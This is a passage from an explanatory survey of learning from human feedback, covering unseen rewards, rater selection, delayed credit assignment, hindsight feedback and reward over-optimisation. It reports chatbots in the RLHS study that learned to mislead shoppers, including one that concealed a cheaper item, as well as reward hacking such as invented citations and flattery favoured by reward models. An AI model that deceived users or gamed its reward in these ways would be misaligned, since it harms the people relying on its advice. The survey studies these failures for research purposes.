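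Many learning algorithms explore by optimism. They assume that an untried action is excellent, try it, and lower their estimate if the reward is disappointing. In the corridor, the agent takes the nearer, smaller coin but does not see the reward, so it never lowers its estimate and keeps taking that coin forever. Parisi and colleagues' agent instead regularly seeks out the combination of state and action it has tried least, even if this looks like a bad move. It does so less often as it gains experience.

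This line of work includes proofs that an agent will eventually learn the best policy if certain conditions hold. The agent must keep a separate record for each state and action, and be able to reach every state from every other. It must be able to see each of the environment's rewards in at least some circumstances. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning that any reward the agent sees is the real one.

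A chat assistant doesn't meet these conditions. It gets too many different prompts to keep a record of each, users may never react to some kinds of reply, and their reactions are sometimes wrong. The theory deals with missing feedback but not mistaken feedback.

If the agent can never see some reward, it may be unable to find the best policy. For such cases, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent cautiously assume that any reward it can never see is as low as possible. In their illustration, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never observes which. After enough attempts, it rules out going left and settles for the gold. This is the best policy for the worst case, but the agent will miss the treasure if there is one.

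It is difficult to tell a reward that is impossible to see from one that is just hard to see. The algorithm adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ to its estimate of each environmental reward, where $N$ is the number of times it has seen that reward. Normally the bonus attracts the agent to unfamiliar actions and shrinks as it learns about them. For a reward it can never see, the bonus would stay large and the agent would keep trying. The algorithm therefore assigns the reward its lowest possible value whenever $N$ is zero. Since this could also keep the agent away from rewards it could see with more effort, a second exploration procedure periodically searches for them. The researchers proved the first limit on how much experience such an agent needs, and the algorithm learned faster than an earlier one on more than four dozen small test problems.

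This kind of caution would make a chat assistant worse. If users never reacted to clarifying questions, the rule would give those questions the lowest possible score and the assistant would stop asking them, much as it would if the rule treated silence as disapproval.

### Plants and cacti

A reward model can improve on worst-case assumptions when the unwatched cases resemble the watched ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room. The robot gains 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

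In one version, the robot could give up 0.2 points per step to see its reward. When training counted unseen rewards as zero, the robot learned to do this all the time. When training ignored the steps with unseen rewards, it learned to do this whenever it watered a plant. When a reward model filled in the missing rewards, the robot learned to water the plants without giving up points to see its reward.

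In another version, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. Formally, this problem has no solution, because nothing the robot sees can show whether the plants on the right need water. But the reward model scored the plants on the right much like those on the left, and the robot did about equally well in both halves.

The researchers then added cacti to the unwatched half. The robot lost a point each time it watered a cactus, but it never saw the penalty. Although its sensors could distinguish cacti from the other plants, it watered them about as often. Similarly, if an assistant's reward model learned only from judgments on casual questions, where a quick and confident answer is welcome, it could favor the same kind of answer when a user asks about the dose of a drug.

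To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. Such models tend to give similar scores to cases like those in the training data and different scores to unfamiliar ones. Training repeatedly drew ten of the models and improved the policy according to whichever gave it the lowest score. The watched half now included cacti, so the robot could learn that some plants shouldn't get water, and the unwatched half contained new kinds of plant. The original robot had watered one of the new kinds about four times per episode. The cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often, and watered the ordinary plants slightly more. This caution protects a new plant that, like a cactus, shouldn't be watered, but it lets a plant that needs water dry out. One judgment from someone who knows the plant could settle whether it needs water,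 which more caution can't do.

### Choosing what to ask

This suggests collecting judgments where the reward model is uncertain, but the reason for the uncertainty matters. Suppose a developer has ten reward models that all fit the existing data, and uses them to compare the blunt and supportive replies to the user who was panicking about a presentation. If all ten give the supportive reply a 50% chance of winning, the choice is a matter of taste, and a rater's answer won't show which model is best. If five give it a 90% chance and five give it 10%, one answer changes the odds between the two groups from even to nine to one.

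Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built a training method on this idea at Google DeepMind. Their reward model has several small networks on top of a shared language model, and disagreement among them indicates uncertainty. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the method uses this uncertainty to choose which two to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched conventional RLHF with 200,000. The earlier methods the paper reviews, several from 2025, had cut the number of labels by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

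Asghari and colleagues also expect that their method would need only a million comparisons to match conventional training with a billion. They extrapolated this thousandfold reduction from runs with at most 200,000 comparisons.

The choice of comparisons accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The conventional version collected all its comparisons on responses from the starting model, while the new method updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, so its comparisons always used responses from the current model. The new method also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevented the collapse the team had seen in other methods of continuous training.

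The experiment also simulated its raters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human choices, supplied the comparisons and scored the final results. The experiment therefore shows that the method needs far fewer comparisons to learn this reward model's preferences. If the reward model had learned to favor flattery from its training data, the method would learn to flatter faster as well.

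Asking only about uncertain cases also loses the main advantage of spot checks, which is that the judged responses represent the rest. The average rating is then a poor guide to how well the assistant does overall, so a developer who selects cases for training still needs a separate random sample to measure performance.

The reward model's scores can also mislead a developer about which cases are difficult. When Nie and colleagues chose prompts for reinforcement learning at Meta, they considered picking those whose responses from the chat model had the lowest average scores. But longer conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, so this rule selected four times too many roleplay and romantic prompts. The team instead chose prompts whose responses varied most in score.

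### Learning from the code that users keep

When people use a coding agent, the project's history shows whether they kept its code, a signal that most chats lack. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used this signal to train a critic, a reward model that scores an agent's work on a whole task. Their data came from 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They divided these into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it has finished.

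Thumbs ratings can reflect accidental clicks, superficial impressions or bugs that users discover later, so the team looked for evidence in the code itself. For 6% of segments, they knew whether the project had accepted the resulting pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. For 4%, they could also calculate code survival:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment that remain in the accepted version}}{\text{all lines that the segment added or changed}}$$

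If an agent writes 200 lines and 150 of them remain, survival is 0.75. Survival is more precise than acceptance, which gives the same label to every segment that contributed to a pull request, even one whose code a person later rewrote.

To use the remaining segments, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 fill in a checklist of 24 features for each one, without seeing the outcome. It recorded, for example, whether the agent had misunderstood the request or skipped tests, and whether the user's next message showed frustration. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict the checklist for every segment, and the outcome where they had one.

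The table compares critics with different training data. The middle column gives the chance that a critic scores a segment whose code survived in full higher than one whose code didn't. For the last column, each critic picked the best of eight attempts at each task from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. This column covers the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

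| Training data | Predicting survival | Success of chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 45% | 45.6% |
| Benchmark tasks and code survival | 65% | 63.6% |
| Benchmark tasks, code survival and checklist | 69% | 73.8% |
| None (random choice) | 50% | 57.9% |

A few thousand real outcomes made a large difference. The critic trained only on benchmark tasks, where automated tests label every attempt, was worse than chance at predicting which code users would keep. The checklist also helped, particularly when the critic judged different agents. The critic did better than random selection on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with or without the checklist, but on attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 it did worse than random without the checklist and better with it.

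However, the checklist's benefit depended on how the team trained the critic. When the critic learned to predict the exact fraction of code that survived instead of whether all of it survived, its choices succeeded only 45.6% of the time. When the critic learned from accepted pull requests, the checklist improved its choices on SWE-bench but made it worse at predicting acceptance. The checklist seems to teach the critic to recognise competent work, which is related to, but not the same as, the work users keep.

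Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critic's predictions could replace real outcomes in training. They trained a coding model separately on three sets of 3,673 segments and tested each version on 500 SWE-bench tasks. The original model solved 46.6% of them. Training on random segments left this almost unchanged at 46.2%, and training on the segments the critic rated highest raised it to 47.8%, a gain of six tasks that could be chance. Training on segments whose code had survived in full raised it to 50.4%. Real outcomes gave better results than the critic's predictions even though survival labels existed for only a small part of the dataset, while the critic's segments could be selected from all of it.

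### Judgments go stale

An assistant's responses change every time the developer retrains it, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike the ones people judged. Nie and colleagues measured the effect on Meta's AI characters. They trained four versions of their reward model between September and December 2024, each on all the preference data collected by then, and tested every version on every batch. Some annotators compared replies in recorded conversations (static data), and others compared a character's replies as they chatted with it (interactive data). The table shows accuracy on the batch from late December.

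| Reward model's latest training data | Static data | Interactive data |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 61.9% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 66.9% |

Other batches show the same pattern. Before retraining, the reward models scored about 55 to 60% on later batches of static data and 50 to 55% on interactive data, where guessing would score 50%. The September model's accuracy fell quickly, from 72.5% on the static data from its own batch to 57.2% on the October batch.

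The old judgments were still valid, but they contained little information about the new replies. Later reward models were about as accurate on the September batch as the September model had been, and Nie and colleagues had kept the annotation guidelines almost unchanged, so new labels rarely contradicted old ones. One possible reason the old judgments helped so little is that each chat model had trained on the scores of an earlier reward model. Its replies would then all do fairly well on the qualities that the reward model could recognise, and differ mainly in ways that the reward model had never learned to judge.

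For a company that updates its assistant every month or two, ten thousand comparisons spread over a year may be more useful than ten thousand collected in January, even though the reward model has less data to learn from at first.

The prompts used in reinforcement learning also become outdated. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model separately on prompts from the latest model's traffic and prompts from earlier models' traffic. Each prompt includes the conversation so far, so the older ones contain replies in an older model's style. In an A/B test, recent prompts raised engagement among active users by 10.6% compared with older prompts, and a measure of how regularly people used the characters by 1.6%. Both figures measure how much people used the product, which may differ from how good the replies were.

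## What changes when feedback comes late or at irregular times?

A developer who keeps collecting new judgments still has to work out what each one refers to. Suppose a user asks an assistant for help with a laptop that won't connect to Wi-Fi.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20:00 | The assistant asks whether other devices can connect |
| 20:02 | It suggests restarting the router, which doesn't help |
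| 20:06 | It finds a wrong network setting, and the laptop connects |
| 20:08 | It explains what went wrong |
| 20:09 | It wishes the user a good evening |
| 20:10 | The user clicks thumbs-up |

When a user gives approval after the assistant's farewell, they may be rewarding the fix, the useful first question, the clear explanation or the whole conversation, but the training data will attach the approval to the farewell. Credit assignment is the task of matching feedback to the actions that earned it. A training method that gets it wrong here reinforces the farewell instead of the help the user valued.

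### Reacting to an agent that keeps moving

Researchers first worked on this problem with robots and simple games, where feedback came a fraction of a second late. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict that signal for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It leaves planning to the trainer, who can disapprove immediately of a move that will cause trouble later.

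When the trainer is attentive, the agent only has to match each signal to an action in the last moment or so, which is a small credit assignment problem. Knox and Stone concluded that people can judge individual actions when they come several seconds apart, but not when the agent takes several a second.

People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, according to MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. For fast agents, TAMER divides each signal among the recent actions, using a probability distribution for the delay. If the signal comes at time $t$, an action that lasted from $t_i$ to $t_{i+1}$ gets the share

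$$w_i = P\big(t - t_{i+1} \le \text{delay} \le t - t_i\big)$$

Suppose an agent acts four times a second, the trainer clicks one second after the agent starts, and the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. If each action gets credit in proportion to the chance that the trainer meant it, the four actions get 8%, 42%, 42% and 8%. A method that ignored the delay would give all the credit to the fourth action, which has only an 8% chance of being the one the trainer meant.

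TAMER makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have left because the agent already behaves well.

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when a method ignores delays in feedback. An agent navigated a small maze, and a program acting as the trainer marked each step good or bad depending on whether it brought the agent closer to the goal. The program delivered 30% of its signals immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. A method that expects immediate feedback would credit 70% of the signals to the wrong step.

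The agent also earned a reward for reaching the goal. Adding the trainer's signals to this reward gave better results than the reward alone when there was no delay, but not when the signals were delayed. The paper also warns that feedback can harm a method that ignores delay, but in the maze result it describes, the feedback only stopped helping.

The team's own method, DQN-TAMER, learns two separate estimates for each action $a$ in situation $s$. One, $\hat Q$, predicts the long-run reward from the task, and the other, $\hat H$, predicts the trainer's approval. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

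$$\alpha_q\,\hat Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat H(s,a)$$

DQN-TAMER handles late feedback by assuming that delays of zero, one and two steps are equally likely. The assumption was wrong, but DQN-TAMER still outperformed the other methods. The weight on approval, $\alpha_h$, shrinks by 0.01% per step, so after 10,000 steps it is 37% of its starting value. When the trainer left after 30 episodes, the agent kept learning from the task reward, while an agent that relied on approval alone appeared to stop improving. A chat assistant has a task reward to fall back on only where a program can check its work.

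Human trainers also seem less accurate when their feedback is slightly late. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), 20 students trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth. They had about half a second per step to respond. Ten judged the car's last action good or bad, and the other ten told it which way to accelerate next. The researchers had explained the solution to everyone, but the instructions were right about twice as often as the judgments.

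Bignold and colleagues suspect that lateness caused much of this gap. The best direction rarely changes from one step to the next, so an instruction that arrives a step late is usually still correct. But an untrained car's actions are largely random, so a late "good" can easily be applied to a bad action. Judging an action may also take more thought than following a simple rule, and the study didn't separate the two explanations.

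### Trainers judge against what they expect

TAMER assumes that a trainer's signal for an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green ones. They told each worker that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

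Workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, labeled with punishments such as a mild electric shock and rewards such as treats. The table shows their ratings of the first step of the third round, which was the same for every dog.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers whose dog had been bad tended to praise the step, while those whose dog had been alright or good tended to criticise it. The difference between the alright and good groups could be chance. People were evidently judging whether the dog had improved, as well as what it did.

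Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves this way, the advantage of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The advantage of an action is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of following the policy from the start. Suppose a dog can take a bad, alright or good route, worth 0, 6 and 10 points. The alright route has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always takes the bad route, and −4 for a dog that always takes the good one. The advantage of the good route falls from 10 to zero as the dog learns to take it every time, so a trainer who bases feedback on the advantage stops giving it once the dog has learned the route.

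MacGlashan and colleagues built a method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. It treats the feedback $f$ as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. At each step $t$, it makes two updates:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The trace $e$ is a running record of the parameter changes that would make recent actions more likely. Positive feedback applies those changes and negative feedback applies the opposite ones, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\alpha$. The delay $d$ leaves out the most recent steps, which the trainer hasn't had time to react to. The decay rate $\lambda$, a number below 1, reduces the credit for older actions.

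The team tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set $d$ to six steps, or 0.2 seconds. The trainer could give feedback of −1, +1 or +4. For −1 and +1, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so an action's credit halved for every 0.45 seconds further back it was. For +4, $\lambda$ was 0.9999, so the credit halved only for every four minutes or so. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, so a +4 rewarded nearly everything the robot had done. By choosing between +1 and +4, the trainer could control how far back the praise applied, which a thumbs button doesn't allow.

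With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours, which included following a ball and going back and forth between two objects. With TAMER, it learned the three simplest but not the two that combined skills. Modest praise could also discourage the action it was meant to reward under TAMER. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball. A single later reward for staying still lowered TAMER's estimate for that action, and the robot drove off. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive feedback makes an action more likely. But one of the researchers did all the training, with techniques that suited COACH, so the experiment was more a demonstration of COACH than a fair comparison.

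*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH algorithm can perform poorly even when the feedback measures the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges for this and two other kinds of feedback.

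### Why feedback thins out

MacGlashan and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which trainers gave less feedback as training went on. Rising expectations or fatigue could explain this. In the experiment by Bignold and colleagues, people trained the car until they believed it had learned or they got tired, and the feedback stopped in either case. Asking for feedback too often can also wear people out. Bignold and colleagues describe research in which a stream of questions from the agent bored and frustrated trainers, some of whom reported that they had "turn[ed] their brain off".

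Users might stop giving an assistant feedback for the same reasons. Someone may click thumbs-up the first time it writes a working spreadsheet formula, but not the tenth time, when they expect it to work. A reward model that counts silence as disapproval would score the tenth formula as a failure. One that ignores silence avoids this mistake but still learns mostly from the answers that surprised people.

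Rising expectations also make approval rates a poor measure of progress. If users expect more each time the assistant improves, the share of responses that get a thumbs-up could stay flat for a year even as its responses get better. Showing people an old and a new response side by side largely avoids this problem, because they judge both by the same standard.

### One reaction for a whole conversation

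Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's AI characters often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored wordy responses higher than questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. Because of the same pattern, another Meta model trained on Love reactions learned to say goodbye. The team's reward models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest response. Nie and colleagues present these as observations and give no figures for the size of the effects.

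Sharing the credit among all the messages in a conversation would include the clarifying question, but in the wifi conversation it would also give the farewell as much credit as the fix. Collecting more conversations might not separate the effect of the farewell from that of the fix, since people say goodbye politely when things have gone well.

Many reinforcement learning methods deal with this by training a second model to predict the final outcome at each step. Each action then gets credit for how much it changes the prediction. The table applies this to the wifi conversation with invented numbers, starting from a 30% chance that the user will eventually click thumbs-up.

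| Message | Predicted chance of a thumbs-up afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about other devices | 40% | +10 points |
| Suggests restarting the router | 25% | −15 points |
| Finds the wrong setting | 70% | +45 points |
| Explains what went wrong | 72% | +2 points |
| Says good evening | 72% | 0 points |

The question gets credit because it makes a fix more likely, and the farewell gets none. The method only works if the predictions are accurate, which requires many rated conversations. It also can't distinguish satisfaction from the urge to click, so a farewell that prompts extra clicks would still get credit.

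Meta's reinforcement learning optimised single replies to fixed conversation histories, so it couldn't credit a question for the answers it led to. Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward, and used them only as an extra score when choosing the best of several responses as training examples.

### Longer tasks and rarer verdicts

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer models on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that this feedback currently arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Feedback on agents that work for hours will come later. Cursor converts the reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, this training made the agent's edits stay in the code 2.28%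 more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

The short cycle keeps the training data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that people are reacting to the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues consider this important because the signal is noisy even with fresh data, and older data would make it harder to learn from and increase the risk of over-optimisation.

Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer background tasks, because users may check back only every few hours or less often. It also expects the feedback to be "crisper", because users will be judging a complete outcome instead of a single edit. But Cursor updates the model on a five-hour cycle. If a user returns after 12 hours, the model may have been replaced twice, and the feedback will be about a version no longer in use.

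A verdict on a complete outcome also gives less information about each step. Suppose the result of a task is the sum of many independent decisions that matter equally. To measure the effect of one decision, a developer has to average out all the others, so the number of verdicts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions. A task with 200 decisions would need about ten times as many verdicts as a task with 20. The user's judgment of the result would have to be much more accurate to make up for that.

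Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the problem of late feedback in attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). In one example, the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, then makes hundreds of valid tool calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. If the task succeeds and training gives every step the same credit, the model may become more likely to repeat the mistake.

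To correct such mistakes, Cursor attaches feedback in words to the step where the model went wrong:

1. Find the faulty message and write a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available.
2. Insert the hint just before that message and calculate the model's probabilities for what to write next. The missing tool becomes less likely and a valid one more likely.
3. Train the model, without the hint, to move its probabilities for that message towards the ones it had with the hint.

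The model also still receives the usual reward for the whole attempt. The method resembles the one Kleine Buening and colleagues used to learn from a user's next message, except that the developer supplies the text and chooses where it goes. Like the instructions in the car experiment, the text has the advantage of showing the model what to do instead of only marking an action as bad.

A person or program still has to find the mistake first. A call to a missing tool produces an error message that is easy to search for, but there may be no error message if the agent misunderstood the request in its third step and spent four hours building the wrong thing. Cursor applied the method to tool use, coding style and communication, but its announcement doesn't separate the method's effect from that of the other changes to Composer 2.5, which included 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

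### Is later feedback better feedback?

Waiting improves a judgment only if the person learns something in the meantime. The share of an agent's code that survives in a project is informative because other people have had time to find the bugs. The simulated airline customers who thanked an agent for unfinished work also judged it at the end, but they knew no more than they had at the start.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared judgments made before and after the consequences were known. In their simulated shop, a customer has a firm requirement, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which of three TVs meets it. The customer then buys one or leaves. With immediate feedback, the customer judges the service before finding out whether the TV really has 8K resolution. With hindsight feedback, the judgment comes afterwards. The researchers scored the true value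 of the outcome to the customer as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable item. For a suitable item, the score was

$$U = \frac{\text{lowest price of any suitable item}}{\text{price the customer paid}}$$

Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customer and what happened after the purchase, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task. The table shows results for a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B after reinforcement learning, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

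| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that customers were very happy with, but that usually sold them the wrong product. One chatbot trained this way recommended a $1,010 TV as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the product information didn't specify the TV's resolution.

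Hindsight helped even when a weaker model simulated the outcomes less accurately. Liang and colleagues argue that this is because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. Even if an optimistic sales pitch raises the customer's expectations, the simulated TV has the same features, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating them.

The researchers also calculated how much a rater can miss by judging too early. If the rater sees the first $N$ steps of the consequences, the estimated difference in value between two policies can be wrong by at most

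$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly later rewards lose importance. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 points at $N = 0$, 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.38 after 30. Most of the benefit can therefore come from a moderate wait, provided that the important consequences don't take much longer to appear.

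Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots based on Llama 3 8B on 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios and rated the service twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
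| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people rated the two chatbots almost identically. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The participants were real people, but a language model gave the training feedback. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched those of a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. This match is reassuring for this shop, but ten scenarios are few and the facts were simple. The participants also weren't spending their own money.

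Hindsight feedback didn't remove every incentive to mislead. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had one for $950 and another for $770. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the first and called it the only suitable option. The customer learned that the dishwasher met the requirement but never found out about the cheaper one, so had no reason to complain. By the formula above, the purchase was worth 0.81 instead of 1. The researchers also tested a version in which the customer learns everything about every item. A shop could simulate this, but real buyers rarely experience it.

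Simulation adds computing time. Generating a full set of comparisons took more than two days, while the training itself took one to two days. The model that simulated the customer needed four graphics processors, and the chatbot needed one. Without simulation, developers would have to let real customers make bad purchases and wait for their complaints.

Outcomes in this shop depend almost entirely on the advice, but the outcomes of career or health advice also depend on luck. Suppose good advice leads to a happy outcome 60% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time, while raters who respond immediately approve of 80% of good advice and 40% of bad. A developer would then need about 20 times as many ratings based on outcomes as immediate ratings to tell good advice from bad. However, immediate ratings fail if the assistant learns to make bad advice sound good. Simulating several outcomes for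 each response would average out the luck, but not any mistakes that the simulator makes every time.

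## Why does training on approval drift away from quality?

Even careful, well-timed feedback leaves some errors in the reward model, and training makes responses that benefit from those errors more common. Suppose one response in 100 cites a study that doesn't exist. The reward model has learned that raters like citations, so it scores these responses above all others, but it ranks the remaining responses correctly against each other. It would be right on at least 98% of randomly chosen pairs, so a developer who checked its accuracy would be satisfied.

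The developer then has the assistant write $n$ responses to each prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling. The user sees an invented study whenever at least one of the $n$ responses contains one, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives its highest scores to 1% of responses. If we sample $n$ responses independently and choose the one with the top score, the chance of choosing one of these mistakes is 1% at $n = 1$, 14.9% at $n = 16$ and 92.4% at $n = 256$. The reward model doesn't get worse as $n$ grows, but choosing the top score selects from the part of the ranking that contains all its mistakes.

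Reinforcement learning exerts the same pressure during training. When a response with an invented study turns up, it gets the highest score, and the algorithm makes similar responses more probable. The next batch contains more of them, so the effect compounds. If these responses score three points above the rest, the ideal policy multiplies their probability by $e^{3/\beta}$ before rescaling, where $\beta$ is the KL penalty. Their share becomes

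$$\frac{0.01\,e^{3/\beta}}{0.01\,e^{3/\beta} + 0.99}$$

That is 2.7% with $\beta = 3$, 17% with $\beta = 1$ and 80% with $\beta = 0.5$. Lowering the penalty has much the same effect as drawing more samples.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Over-optimisation is training past the point at which a higher proxy reward still means higher quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where that point lies. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality because human judgments would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

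As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(u - v\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(u - v \log d)$$

Here $u$ sets the early gain and $v$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, with different values for each method. If $u = 1$ and $v = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = 2$, which means choosing from about 150 responses, and choosing from more makes the answers worse. The team settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

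Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings

$$\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

points of quality on average. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so progress is slower but never reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were better in the judged examples, for instance, the proxy may go on rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping.

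Larger reward models had a smaller $v$, so quality peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same labels gained nothing, while collecting four times as many labels gave a substantial improvement. The team tested only two policy sizes. The larger policy improved less, since it started from a higher level, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

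The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the proxies erred only because they had limited data and capacity. Human labels add the raters' own mistakes. The gold score wouldn't reflect those mistakes, so true quality could start to fall while it was still rising.

### What more labels buy

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, but later research finds the same pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, finds it consistent across training methods and model sizes, and warns that evaluators that reason more aren't necessarily harder to exploit. Methods with no separate reward model, such as DPO, also over-optimise. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a comparison in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

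Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each response's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and contains no information about any others, so a policy can gain only by choosing well among the judged ones. The best of $m$ normal draws beats the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. A limit $K$ on the KL distance caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together these give

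$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the labels by only 14%. The formula also suggests how far to train. Each tenfold increase in labels justifies about 2.3 more units of KL distance, and going further risks over-optimisation.

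To test this, the team trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. The exact shape is uncertain because $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, but gains proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. The curve kept its shape when simulated rater noise changed a third of the labels. However, this noise was random, and the team reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a policy.

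Researchers at Apple have revised the other half of the formula, the link between distance and gain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the ideal policy's gain in the score it optimises is exactly

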